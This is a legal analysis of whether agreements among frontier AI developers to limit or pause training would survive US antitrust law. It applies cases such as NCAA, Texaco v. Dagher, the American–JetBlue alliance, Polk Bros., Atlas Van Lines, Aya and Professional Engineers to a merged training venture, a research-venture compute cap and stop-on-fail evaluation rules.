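College football also needs some agreement among competitors, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984) explains. Teams must agree on the size of the field, the number of players and how much violence to allow. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) also required athletes to attend class and prohibited colleges from paying them, which helped distinguish college football from minor professional sports. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that a college could not keep such standards on its own, because its team might soon be unable to compete. He declined to apply the per se rule, since some restraints in the industry were "essential if the product is to be available at all".

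The NCAA's television plan for 1982 to 1985 let ABC and CBS each show 14 live broadcasts a season, and each network promised the colleges at least $131.75 million over the four years. No team could appear more than six times in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia belonged to a group of football colleges that had negotiated a contract with NBC allowing more appearances and paying more money. The NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part, in other sports as well as football. Most of the group's members backed away as a result, and Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

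The trial judge found that colleges would have televised many more games without the plan, especially on local stations. The judge also found that the networks paid large fees partly because the NCAA limited the number of televised games, so a network's broadcast would not have to compete with other college games.

He also found that the controls kept prices from reflecting demand. On one weekend in 1981, more than 200 stations carried Oklahoma's game against the University of Southern California, while four carried a game between The Citadel and Appalachian State, neither of which was well known for football. All four teams received the same fee. In a free market, the more popular game would have earned far more. Every witness who addressed the point agreed that the controls did nothing for viewers.

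The NCAA relied on *BMI*, arguing that its plan was a joint venture that helped colleges sell their broadcasts. Stevens replied that a more efficient way of selling games should have led to more games at lower prices, but the plan had led to fewer games at higher prices. The NCAA also did not sell a combined package that no college could offer alone. The networks still chose individual games and dealt with individual colleges, but at essentially fixed prices and within a fixed number of broadcasts. The composers in *BMI* had accepted no limit on how much music they could sell.

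The NCAA also argued that it had no market power, meaning the power to raise prices above the competitive level. Stevens held that it had this power, because advertisers paid extra to reach college football's audience. He added that competitors who adopt a naked limit on price or output must justify it even if nobody has proved market power.

When Stevens wrote about academic standards, he was explaining why a particular kind of sport needs common standards. Developers who fear pausing alone might recognize their own situation in his reasoning, but frontier models do not depend on common rules in that way. He also did not extend that reasoning to the television plan, although the same colleges had adopted both the standards and the plan.

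### Equilon and the price of petrol

The companies in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006) had integrated much further than the football colleges. Texaco and Shell had once been "fierce competitors" in every part of the oil business, as the Department of Justice noted in its brief. In 1998 they formed Equilon to refine and sell their petrol in the western United States. Motiva, a sister company that also had a third partner, did the same in the east. The companies put all their American refining and marketing into the two ventures and shared the risks and profits. They expected to save up to $800 million a year nationwide.

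The Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington reviewed the plan. They allowed Equilon to go ahead after the companies agreed to sell some assets and make other changes, but did not restrict how it priced its petrol. Equilon kept both brand names and charged service stations the same price for each. Texaco and Shell station owners sued, claiming that the single price was per se illegal.

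The trial judge ruled for the oil companies. According to Mondaq's *Are Your Lawful Joint Ventures Pricing Decisions Putting You at Risk*, he reasoned that every venture has to price what it sells, so a ban on pricing several brands together would in effect make joint ventures between makers of competing products illegal per se. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc* (2004). The majority thought the companies were asking for an exception to the rule against price fixing, and applied the ancillary restraints doctrine, which required them to explain why Equilon needed to charge the same price for both brands, not merely why they had formed it. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez dissented. He saw nothing radical in Equilon setting its own prices, since it owned the refineries, the storage and the distribution network.

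The Supreme Court agreed with Fernandez 8–0, with Justice Samuel Alito not taking part. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Texaco and Shell no longer competed to sell petrol to western service stations and instead took part in that market together, as investors in Equilon. The single price might be price fixing "in a literal sense", but it was "not price fixing in the antitrust sense". The station owners had apparently conceded that Equilon could have sold all its petrol under one brand at one price, and Thomas saw no reason to treat it differently because it kept two brands.

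Thomas then explained why the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong test. The ancillary restraints doctrine governs "restrictions imposed by a legitimate business collaboration", such as a joint venture, "on nonventure activities". It did not apply because the station owners were challenging "the core activity of the joint venture itself", the pricing of goods that Equilon made and sold. He added that the pricing would have passed the test anyway, since it was clearly ancillary to selling those goods.

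Equilon did not have to prove that it needed a single price for its own products, but a venture that restricts its members' separate businesses must justify the restriction as ancillary. The U.S. Department of Justice still read Texaco v. Dagher this way in February 2026, when it described the ancillary restraints doctrine as a defence for ventures that restrict activities outside the collaboration.

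Whittemore notes in *Dagher v. Saudi Refining Inc*, a summary of the Ninth Circuit case, that Texaco and Shell had also promised not to compete with the ventures. That promise covered the two companies' conduct outside Equilon, so the Supreme Court's ruling on Equilon's prices did not settle whether the promise was lawful.

### What the station owners did not argue

The ruling is narrow. Thomas presumed Equilon was a lawful venture because regulators had approved it and the station owners did not call it a sham. Had they challenged Equilon itself, he wrote, they would have had to show under the rule of reason that creating it harmed competition. They could also have challenged the single price under the rule of reason, but relied entirely on the per se rule and the quick look. The Court therefore never decided whether western motorists had paid more because of Equilon.

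Thomas cited *Citizen Publishing*, the case about Tucson's two newspapers, as an example of a restriction on non-venture activities. The comparison is awkward because the newspapers' jointly owned company also charged joint prices for two brands, and the Court had condemned the arrangement. The cases probably differ because the newspapers remained separate businesses with their own newsrooms, and because the government had attacked the agreement behind their company as a means of ending competition, a claim nobody made against Equilon.

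Thomas also described Equilon's pricing as the decision of "a single entity", but left open whether Section 1 applies to joint ventures at all. Four years later, *American Needle* held that a jointly owned company's decisions can still be agreements among its owners. One difference that helps reconcile the two cases is that Texaco and Shell had left the western petrol market except through Equilon, whereas the football teams in *American Needle* each still had their own brand to promote. *Dagher* should therefore protect a venture more reliably if its members have stopped competing in the business whose output it controls.

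### American and JetBlue's shared schedule

American Airlines and JetBlue called their Northeast Alliance a joint venture, but they integrated much less than Texaco and Shell did. After announcing it in July 2020, they planned most of their flights to and from New York and Boston as if they were one airline. They had competed on 29 non-stop routes there. American was one of four airlines that together had about 80% of domestic air travel, and JetBlue had a reputation for undercutting large airlines like these.

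Under the alliance, the two airlines drew up a joint schedule and pooled their airport gates and their take-off and landing slots. They also shared revenue, because they wanted an arrangement in which neither would care whose plane a passenger chose. Each kept a base amount calculated from its past performance, and they divided the rest according to how much capacity each supplied. But they remained separate companies with their own fleets and continued to compete outside the alliance. Under their contract, each would also continue to set its own fares.

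The federal government, six states and the District of Columbia sued the airlines in 2021. After a month-long trial, Judge Leo Sorokin of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled against the airlines in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* (2023). The First Circuit upheld his ruling in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* (2024), an opinion by Judge Kayatta that sets out Sorokin's findings.

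Sorokin found that the alliance had reduced capacity, flight frequency or customer choice on several routes, some of them busy. On at least 13 routes involving New York's LaGuardia airport, the airlines had assigned the route to one of them and the other had stopped flying it. American, for example, stopped flying between LaGuardia and Boston. On routes they both still served, they no longer scheduled competing flights at the same time of day.

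American replied that the alliance had produced more flights, more seats and nearly 50 new non-stop routes. Sorokin did not accept this, because the evidence was largely the airlines' own slides, which lacked reliable sources. The airlines had added flights in New York partly by moving planes from elsewhere, and he found no proof that the alliance had enlarged either fleet. Some growth reflected the recovery from the pandemic, and some would have happened anyway.

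Sorokin also doubted that the contract's safeguards would hold. At the end of 2021, JetBlue owed American more than $200 million under the revenue-sharing formula, but American accepted $27 million, and the airlines did not amend the contract. If they could ignore a term worth that much, he saw little reason to trust other terms meant to protect competition. Developers who promised to lift a training limit on a fixed date, or to exempt certain projects from it, would likewise need to show that they kept their promises.

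On appeal, American complained that Sorokin had condemned a joint venture after only a quick look. Kayatta answered that the "joint venture" label meant little, since "one could describe price fixing as a joint venture". He thought a month of testimony and more than a thousand exhibits amounted to much more than a quick look. The airlines had lost under the rule of reason because they had reduced output and shown no benefit they could not have achieved with a looser arrangement. Sorokin was willing to assume only one benefit, more flexible rewards for frequent flyers, and it was tiny compared with the harm.

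The decision does not conflict with *Dagher*, which protected Equilon's pricing because it was the venture's "core activity". Sorokin did find that dividing up routes was at the core of the airlines' alliance, and counted this against them. But Equilon had a large business of its own and set prices as part of running it. The airlines continued to run two businesses, and their alliance was largely an agreement on how the two would stop competing. A restraint is therefore not a core activity in the *Dagher* sense merely because the members consider it the most important part of their deal.

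JetBlue left the alliance soon after Sorokin prohibited it. American asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined. *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Sicalides, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's majority cited the decision against the alliance as a development in the law when the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines.

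### Whose business each limit restricts

To apply *Dagher* to the three model ventures, a lawyer would take each decision separately and ask whose business it restricts.

| Decision | Business it restricts | Protection from the per se rule under *Dagher* |
|---|---|---|
| The merged company sets the price of models it sells itself | The company's | Strong |
| The merged company schedules six runs instead of ten | The company's, though it also affects members' sales | Probable, if the company really makes the decision |
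| Members promise not to train above the threshold outside the merged company | The members' | None |
| The research venture chooses its projects and how to use its computing power | The venture's | Strong |
| The research venture's members start no run above 10²⁷ operations | The members' | None |
| A failed test at the evaluation body stops training | The members' | None |

A restriction without protection under *Dagher* may still be lawful if the members can show that it is ancillary.

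### The merged company's six runs

The merged training venture's decision to carry out six of ten possible runs resembles a decision by Equilon to close a refinery, because in each case one company owns the equipment and chooses how to use it. Some of the ten runs may have been near duplicates, planned only because four developers were each trying to build a similar model. A single developer would not train the same model four times, and a court would have little reason to treat dropping the duplicates as cartel conduct.

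The resemblance to Dagher is weaker if the members agree on six training runs before they form the company and write that number into its founding contract. The number would then look like a condition on which four competitors agreed to merge their training, whereas a number the company's managers chose later would be a business decision. The members also still compete to sell their existing models, while Texaco and Shell had stopped competing to sell petrol in the western United States.

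How the company sells its new models matters too. Equilon sold petrol directly to service stations. If the merged company only trained the models and its four members sold them, the company could still set the fee it charged each member. But if the members agreed on what to charge their own customers, they would be fixing prices in a business they had not merged.

Even if *Dagher* protects the schedule from the per se rule, a plaintiff can challenge it under the rule of reason. The football and airline cases suggest what the evidence would be. The plaintiff would start with the members' plans for ten runs and argue that customers had lost four of them. The company might answer that the number of runs is a poor measure of output. Suppose the ten separate runs would each have used 2 × 10²⁷ operations, or 2 × 10²⁸ in total. If pooling chips lets the company carry out six runs of 4 × 10²⁷, it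 would use 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 20% more computation in 40% fewer runs.

That answer would be stronger if the larger runs produced better models at lower prices. It would be weaker if the extra chips came from the members' other products, because Sorokin refused to credit the airlines with growth in New York achieved by shrinking elsewhere. The plaintiff could also point out that customers who used to choose among four developers' new models can now buy only one company's. And if the company chose six runs because its owners wanted slower progress, it would have trouble arguing that the schedule increased output.

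A plaintiff could instead challenge the company's formation, a route that Thomas's opinion expressly left open, and the venture would also face merger review. Texaco and Shell could defend Equilon with a long record of expected savings. The developers would need similar evidence of the gains from pooling their chips and researchers.

### The research venture's cap and the failed test

The research venture can rely on *Dagher* for everything its laboratory does. It may study one danger before another, delay an experiment or decide that its own researchers will train no model above 10²⁷ operations. Those choices concern the laboratory's own work, even though four competitors appoint its managers. The cap on the members' runs is outside the venture's business because it restricts four companies that the venture does not own, and that would be true even if the laboratory's managers had proposed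 it. Similarly, the evaluation body can choose its tests, but the training that stops after a failed test belongs to the developers.

The members might try to bring the cap inside the venture by describing its business more broadly, as jointly offering "responsibly developed AI" rather than joint safety research. They could then say that the product's quality depends on every member's restraint. *NCAA* gives this some support, since Stevens accepted that college football was a distinct product partly because the colleges had agreed not to pay their players. Customers might also value a common standard of caution that no developer could sustain alone.

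But each developer would still train and sell its own models and keep its own profits, so the four would not have a joint product in the way Equilon did. Kayatta also quoted the Supreme Court's later warning in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that companies cannot "relabel a restraint as a product feature" to escape Section 1. If they could, the pipe makers in *Addyston Pipe* might have defended their agreement by claiming that stability was their product. The research venture's members would do better to admit that the cap restricts their separate businesses and try to show that the research needs it.

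## Limits on the members' own training and the test of reasonable necessity

The research venture's cap and both stop-on-fail rules escape the per se rule only if they are ancillary, because *Dagher* does not protect them. Judges developed the modern version of Taft's test in two cases from the 1980s, one about neighbouring shops and the other about removal vans. In both, working together had exposed a company to a new risk, and the restraint guarded against it. Members of an AI venture would need to show that their training limit guards against a risk created by their own collaboration.

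### Two shops in one building

In 1972, Polk Bros. and Forest City planned to open stores side by side in Burbank, Illinois. Polk sold appliances and furniture, Forest City sold building materials and tools, and both expected customers to like buying everything for a home in one place. Polk built one building with separate entrances and a shared car park. Forest City promised not to sell furniture or large appliances there, and Polk promised not to sell lumber, tools, paint or plumbing supplies. A decade later, Forest City's new managers wanted to sell large appliances, and Polk sued to stop them.

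The trial judge sided with Forest City because the companies had divided a market, which is normally illegal per se. The judge accepted that Polk would never have joined the project without the promise, but concluded that a promise so important could not be merely ancillary. In *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), Judge Frank Easterbrook replied that this put the dictionary meaning of "ancillary" ahead of the purpose of antitrust law. If a productive venture cannot start without a restraint, that is a reason to treat the restraint as ancillary. He asked whether the restraint, "viewed at the time it was adopted", may promote the success of a collaboration that promises greater output.

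Forest City's promise to Polk passed the test easily. Polk did about 80% of its business in large appliances and spent heavily on advertising and demonstrating them. Without the promise, Forest City could have kept its televisions in their boxes, waited for Polk's staff to persuade a customer and then offered a lower price next door. This is free riding, or taking a benefit that somebody else has paid for. Polk would have demonstrated less in response, or not built the store.

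By 1982 the building was up, and the promise did nothing except suppress competition. But Easterbrook thought the promise should be judged as of when it was made, since companies will share premises or secrets only if they can rely on promises made at the start. Members of a research venture could make the same argument if their research failed, because the failure would not show that the cap had been naked from the beginning. They would still need to explain how the cap could have helped the research when they signed the contract.

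Easterbrook also wrote, in defense of cooperation that produces something, that "the war of all against all is not a good model for any economy". Developers who fear a race might want to quote that line, but his example of a naked restraint was two people who meet one day and decide not to compete.

### Free riding at Atlas Van Lines

Atlas, the sixth-largest interstate moving company in the United States, worked through 490 independent local agents, who found customers, packed and drove. Atlas planned routes, trained drivers, advertised nationally and insured the shipments. After deregulation began in 1979, agents could easily get their own authority to move goods between states. An agent could then attract a customer with Atlas's name, use Atlas's equipment and carry the shipment on its own account without paying Atlas anything. Atlas might still be liable if the agent damaged the furniture.

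In February 1982, Atlas announced that it would drop any agent that continued to do this. Agents could keep their own interstate business only by moving it to a separate company that had a new name and did not use Atlas's facilities or services. Eight current and former agents sued, calling the policy a boycott.

In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* (1986), Judge Robert Bork agreed with the plaintiffs that the policy was an agreement among competitors, since the agents competed with Atlas and several of them sat on its board. He still ruled for Atlas, because if agents used training and advertising that Atlas paid for to compete against it, Atlas would provide less of both and customers would get worse service. To be ancillary, he wrote, a restraint must be "subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction", meaning that it makes the main transaction work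 better. If part of a restraint suppresses competition without adding efficiency, the restraint is "to that extent, not ancillary".

That last rule could hurt a venture that adopts a broad training limit for a narrow reason. Atlas barred its agents from using Atlas's resources to compete with it, but let them compete using their own. The research venture's cap is broader because it applies even to a training run that uses none of the venture's chips or results.

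Bork relied heavily on Atlas's small market share of 5.1% to 6%. If Atlas and its agents had cut their output by a tenth, the rest of the industry could have replaced the loss by growing about 0.6%. If four developers with 90% of sales cut their output by a tenth, the remaining developers would have to grow by 90% to replace it. Bork thought that ancillary restraints in a venture too small to affect prices should simply be lawful. Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the result but objected to making market share the whole test, and would have continued to weigh a restraint's harms against its benefits. The disagreement hardly matters for developers this large, because their market share would count against them under either approach.

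### May promote, plausible or reasonably necessary

Appeals courts have since described the required link between a restraint and a venture in different words.

| Case | Link the court looks for | Federal trial courts it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Polk Bros.* (Seventh Circuit, 1985) | The restraint "may promote" the venture's success | Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin |
| *Elizabeth Place* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) | There is "a plausible way" in which it contributes to the venture's efficiencies | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
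| *Aya* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | It is "reasonably necessary" to the collaboration's purpose | California and eight other western states |

*Medical Center at Elizabeth Place v. Atrium Health System* concerned a hospital in Dayton, Ohio, that 60 doctors and one company opened in 2006. Four established hospitals had formed a joint operating company, Premier, and merged some of their functions. They made up a dominant network in the area, according to the court (Caselaw Access Project). The new hospital accused them of pressing insurers and doctors not to deal with it. Jones Day (2019) reports that the Sixth Circuit did not treat the policies towards insurers and doctors as core activities under *Dagher*, but found them "reasonably ancillary". The judges split two to one (McDermott Will & Emery, 2019). The ruling is encouraging for large developers because the hospitals avoided the per se rule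 despite their dominance.

The Ninth Circuit's *Aya Healthcare Services, Inc. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc* (2021) concerned two rival agencies that supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. When AMN had more orders than it could fill, it passed some to Aya, which promised not to recruit AMN's employees. Aya later began approaching AMN's recruiters. AMN suspended Aya, according to Winston & Strawn's *First Federal Appellate Court Confirms Rule of Reason Analysis Applies*, and Aya sued. The court accepted, as Oncidi's *Aya Healthcare Servs. v. AMN Healthcare, Inc* (2021) explains, that hospitals got more nurses because AMN could pass on orders without endangering the staff network it had built.

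Severson, a law firm, divides the *Aya* test into two parts. First, the restraint must be subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction, which is Bork's formula. Second, it must be reasonably necessary to achieve that transaction's pro-competitive purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, so plaintiffs may well sue them there. A federal trial judge in California must apply *Aya* and can treat other circuits' opinions only as advice. Developers should therefore plan for the *Aya* wording, which is the strictest of the three.

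The wording would matter most when a limit helps a venture only slightly. If a cap on training made a few more engineers available for research, a judge could find that it "may promote" the research without finding it reasonably necessary. But Bork doubted that courts should try to measure degrees of necessity. Even in *Aya*, the judges did not require proof that AMN and Aya needed the promise to work together.

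The lenient wordings also have limits. Easterbrook returned to the subject in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), 38 years after *Polk Bros.* McDonald's contracts had barred franchisees from hiring one another's workers until six months after those workers left, unless their current employer released them, according to Bloomberg Law's *7th Cir. Revives Ex-McDonald's Workers' No-Poach Antitrust Suit* (2023). The trial judge had thought the hiring clause was ancillary because a franchise agreement increases output by adding restaurants. Easterbrook disagreed. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, he quoted a leading treatise's warning that a restraint is not ancillary "merely because it accompanies some other agreement that is itself lawful", and asked how the clause itself helped to produce restaurant food.

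It might have done so if restaurants paid to train workers and other restaurants then hired them away. But the clause might also have let restaurants hold down the pay of workers who had invested in their own skills. Easterbrook sent the case back for the trial court to consider this and the clause's national reach and duration. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Rejects Dismissal of Franchisee No-Poach Clause Challenge* points out that Judge Kenneth Ripple added that the court had taken no position on the merits.

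Daniel Sweat argues in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* that the McDonald's decision directly contradicts *Polk Bros.* The two opinions are in some tension because Easterbrook had earlier been satisfied if a restraint "arguably" promoted productivity. But in *Polk Bros.* he had findings from a full trial that the promise made the store possible, whereas the McDonald's case had ended before anybody proved what the clause was for. In both opinions he also looked at the particular restraint's effect on output. The research venture's members would therefore gain little from proving only that their laboratory was valuable.

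In *Snow v. Align Technology, Inc.*, a California court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a naked restraint even though the two dental aligner suppliers involved had a business relationship, according to *Chapter IV Joint Ventures*. Developers could likewise fail to get a case dismissed at the start and have to go through the costly exchange of documents.

### The Three Tenors and the acid makers

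PolyGram and Warner each owned an older album by the Three Tenors, a trio of opera singers. In the late 1990s the companies formed a venture to distribute a new album, recorded at a 1998 concert in Paris, and agreed to share its costs and profits. They then worried that customers would buy the older albums instead, so they agreed to a moratorium of about ten weeks around the launch, during which neither would discount or advertise its older album.

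The Federal Trade Commission held the moratorium unlawful even though it was brief, the venture was real and the new album was a distinct product. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *PolyGram Holding, Inc. v. FTC* (2005). PolyGram argued that the older albums would get a free ride on advertising for the new one. Judge Douglas Ginsburg answered that the supposed free riding was only competition from products outside the venture. He doubted that customers benefit from a new product that is profitable only if older products stop competing with it.

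The same court had ruled for Atlas nineteen years earlier because Atlas's agents were using its equipment, trained staff and name to take customers. The older Three Tenors albums gained at most some extra publicity, as any product may when a similar one is advertised. A developer that trains its own model with its own chips while the research venture is running looks more like the owner of an old album than like one of Atlas's agents. The research venture's case is weaker than PolyGram's in one respect. Its laboratory does not sell models, so its members cannot say that the cap would help them sell the venture's product.

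*PolyGram* also shows that a company can lose even without the per se rule. The Commission presumed that the moratorium was harmful because of what it restricted, then gave PolyGram a chance to offer a plausible justification. This approach is close to quick-look review. Members whose training limit failed the ancillary test might get the same treatment, but they would still need a better justification than PolyGram's.

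*In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation* (2012) is the most helpful precedent for developers, because companies in that case shut down production and still avoided the per se rule. Canadian mining companies produced sulfuric acid as a by-product of smelting and could supply it far more cheaply than American manufacturers could, but had no distribution network in the United States. Under the disputed agreements, American manufacturers closed plants and distributed Canadian acid to their customers instead. Buyers sued, calling the closures an agreement to restrict output.

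Judge Richard Posner applied the rule of reason. He thought it enough that a practice "could reasonably have been believed to promote" productive enterprise when the companies adopted it. According to Mondaq, the deals combined the manufacturers' distribution networks with the mining companies' lower costs, and the American price of acid fell significantly. The buyers lost because they had declined to argue their case under the rule of reason. Forest City had also relied only on the per se rule in *Polk Bros.*, as had the station owners in *Dagher*.

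The merged training venture could use this case. Its members give up their own large runs, but they receive models from a jointly owned company that may be able to train them more cheaply. The promise not to train outside the company would then resemble closing a plant whose product someone else could replace at lower cost. In the research venture, nothing replaces the ten runs. Its members stop making new frontier models and get research papers in return, which are no substitute for a customer who wants a better model.

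### Secrets and free riding

A venture's members could offer several reasons for a training limit. One is that it protects what they share. Suppose one developer has an unpublished training method, and the venture's researchers want to study its dangers. Engineers from the other three developers would learn the method, so the first may refuse to share it unless the others promise not to use it in their own models. This is close to Easterbrook's example of an employer who trusts a salesman with customer lists because the salesman has promised not to compete.

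The promise would be a training limit, since it restricts what the other three may train, but it would cover only runs that used the shared method and would probably be ancillary. The members could reply that a ban on all large runs would be easier to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell how a company trained a model. Employers use a similar argument for banning a former salesman from an entire line of business rather than only from using the list. This argument might support a broader limit for a few months after a member reveals something valuable. But the cap begins on the first day, before the members have shared any secrets, and it applies equally to a developer that never learns one.

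The risk of free riding also gives the members good reason for some restrictions. A developer could send its weakest researchers, deliver its chips late and keep its best people for its own training run, then use the findings the others had paid for. But a firm commitment to supply named researchers and chips by set dates would prevent this, and a member that kept the commitment could also train a model without taking anything from its partners.

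Developers sometimes have another kind of free riding in mind, in which three of them pause and the fourth gains customers by continuing to train. But the fourth developer is using its own money to offer something that customers want, which *PolyGram* treats as competition. Calling it free riding would also make the argument circular, since the three would lose those customers only because they had stopped training.

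### Researchers, chips and valid tests

The research venture's most practical argument for limiting its members' own training is that chips and skilled people are scarce. If a member could not buy extra chips in time, it would have to take them from its own training. But each member's $250 million of computing power is enough for only one-eighth of a training run, at the assumed cost of $2 billion a run.

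A developer that had planned a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations could give the venture an eighth of its chips' time and still complete a run of 1.75 × 10²⁷, which the cap prohibits. The cap also does not ensure that the chips it frees go to research rather than to smaller runs. The shortage would therefore justify requiring members to reserve chips for the venture, and perhaps to delay a particular run that needed the same chips. Under Bork's rule, the rest of the cap would not be ancillary.

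Similarly, a developer might need to postpone a training run if the 50 researchers it had promised to the laboratory were the people who would have carried it out. But safety researchers often do different work from the engineers who run the chips, so the members would need evidence about specific people and dates. General testimony that everyone was busy would not show that the cap was reasonably necessary for the laboratory.

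Testing creates a different problem, because a model changes as its developer trains it. If tests take three weeks and training continues meanwhile, the results describe a version three weeks out of date, and the model might since have learned to do something new. An evaluation body that wants to certify the current version can reasonably ask the developer to leave it unchanged until the tests finish. That would also limit training, but only for the length of the tests and only for the model being tested.

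This reason supports a stop-on-fail rule only weakly, because the body needs the model to stay unchanged during testing, and the rule takes effect afterwards. If training resumes, the failed result is still accurate for the version tested, though it is a less useful guide to the new one. The body could ask for another freeze when the developer submits a corrected model. Before then, the developer may need to train the model further to fix the fault, so a complete halt could delay the retest.

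The research venture could make a similar argument. Its researchers might spend months studying a model and find on publication that newer models behaved differently. But they could keep a copy of the old model and finish their experiments on it. Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models in 2025 were useful even though OpenAI had launched a newer model by the time the results came out. If the risk of outdated findings justified a cap, companies could suspend product development whenever they set up joint research into their products.

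### The incentive to race

The remaining reason is probably the one the developers care about most. They might say that while rivals are training, no company can risk letting safety research slow it down, so the research will be useful only if the race stops. This may describe their situation correctly, but it does not show that the laboratory needs limits on its members' training in order to work, because the members would fear one another's training just as much if the venture had never existed.

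In *Polk Bros.*, by contrast, Polk needed protection because it had invited a competitor to share its site. AMN needed it because it was sending work to a rival. The members might refuse to start without the cap, just as Polk would have refused to build without its neighbour's promise, but their reason would be different. Polk feared that its neighbour would exploit its spending on demonstrations. A developer that withholds its researchers until its rivals stop training is using the research to bargain for a pause.

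Courts might consider the argument under the rule of reason if the law accepts safety as a benefit to competition. Under the ancillary restraints test, the argument amounts to a desire for less competition, and adding it to the better reasons would not extend what any of them can justify.

### The research cap and the two stop-on-fail rules

On these facts, the research venture's cap would probably fail the Ninth Circuit's test. The members have good reasons to reserve chips and researchers and to restrict the use of shared methods, but none of those reasons requires every member to give up all runs above 10²⁷ operations for a year. The cap would have a better chance under more lenient versions of the test. A court in Ohio might find it plausible that a pause would help staff the laboratory, and then assess the cap's breadth under the rule of reason. Even there, *Deslandes* would help the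 plaintiffs argue that a cap is not ancillary merely because it appears in the same contract as good research.

The individual stop-on-fail rule is more closely tied to the venture's work, because its effect depends on the body's own test. The members' best argument is that the body offers customers an assurance, which a developer would damage for everyone if it kept training a failed model while advertising its membership. This resembles Atlas's concern about agents who used its name for shipments it did not control. The comparison supports withdrawing the certificate, and perhaps expelling the developer. It supports a halt to training only if customers rely on the body to vouch for models during training as well as for those on sale. That is a question of fact, and a developer that sells only finished models would have trouble proving it.

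A court could therefore uphold or strike down the individual rule. The members would improve their chances if the halt covered only the model that had failed, allowed training needed to correct the fault, and ended when the model passed. As drafted in the model venture, the rule stops the failing developer from training any model, even a separate one that nobody has tested, until the agreed thresholds are met.

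The collective rule is harder to defend because it also stops developers whose models have not failed. Its best justification is that developers would accept tougher tests if failing did not let their rivals overtake them. The venture does create this danger, since a developer outside the evaluation body would not have to stop after failing a test. But the danger is only that rivals will keep competing, and they would take nothing that the failing developer had contributed. The rule also uses one training limit to make another bearable. And it weakens the reward for building a safer model, because a developer that passes every test has to stop whenever a rival fails.

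Members could more easily argue that a pause was reasonably necessary under Alaga and Schuett's narrower idea of stopping only similar models. If one developer's model failed because of a training method that another developer also used, the body might reasonably ask to test the second model and have it left unchanged for a few weeks. A rule limited to that could be reasonably necessary to the testing. But halting a third developer's unrelated model would give the body no information it needed, and a court would probably treat a rule requiring it as a naked restraint.

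## Whether safety counts as a benefit to competition

A training limit that passes the ancillary restraints test must still survive the rule of reason. Under that rule, if a plaintiff proves that the limit harms competition, the venture's members must show that it also benefits competition. Lawyers call a benefit cognisable if a court may weigh it against the harm, and greater safety alone may not qualify.

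### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures for clients. Its code of ethics prohibited members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

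When the federal government sued in 1972, the society admitted the ban and defended it as a safety measure. It argued that good design takes time, so engineers who had to bid low would be tempted to do inferior work, and that clients who hired the lowest bidder regardless of skill would endanger the public. It also had a plausible economic argument. Engineers' fees made up about 5% of construction costs, but their work determined 50% to 80% of those costs, so a client who saved on the design could lose far more on the building.

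The trial judge condemned the ban without deciding whether bidding had ever led to dangerous work, and Justice John Paul Stevens held that no such finding was needed. Despite its name, he wrote, the rule of reason allows only arguments about a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument in its favour. He called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He also noted that the defence depended on the harm to competition, since the ban could protect quality only if it kept fees higher than bidding would have.

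Stevens reasoned that Congress expected competition to improve safety and quality as well as price, because customers can choose among rival offers. He allowed for possible exceptions but held that the Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act. An industry that wants less competition has to ask Congress, which has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others. Stevens cited Taft, who had rejected the pipe makers' defense that they were preventing ruinous competition for much the same reason.

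Felstead applies the case to an agreed pause and doubts that a court would listen to an argument that competition is too dangerous for one industry. The research venture's cap has the same weakness as the bidding ban. If the cap makes AI safer because developers train fewer powerful models, the benefit comes directly from the loss of competition.

The decision still allows individual buyers and sellers to be cautious. Stevens thought a client might sensibly care more about safety than price, and an engineer might sensibly refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers roughly as the society wanted. But Stevens held that one buyer's preference did not entitle sellers to impose it on every other buyer. Similarly, a bank could refuse to use any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, but its refusal would not entitle four developers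 to agree to stop offering such models to everyone.

A footnote in the opinion helps the developers a little. Stevens noted that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how companies market a product, if the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were "reasonably ancillary" to protecting the public or the seller. He cited *Tripoli Co. v. Wella Corp.* (1970), in which a supplier of professional hair products had restricted a wholesaler's sales to the public. But Wella was one company controlling the distribution of its own goods. Four rivals with 90% of sales could hardly claim that a cap on their training had no anticompetitive effect.

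Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, did not go as far as the majority in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. He declined to suggest that every ethical rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was unlawful. He wanted courts to keep some flexibility for professions that had long regulated themselves, but AI developers have no comparable history.

### The dentists' X-rays and the trial lawyers' boycott

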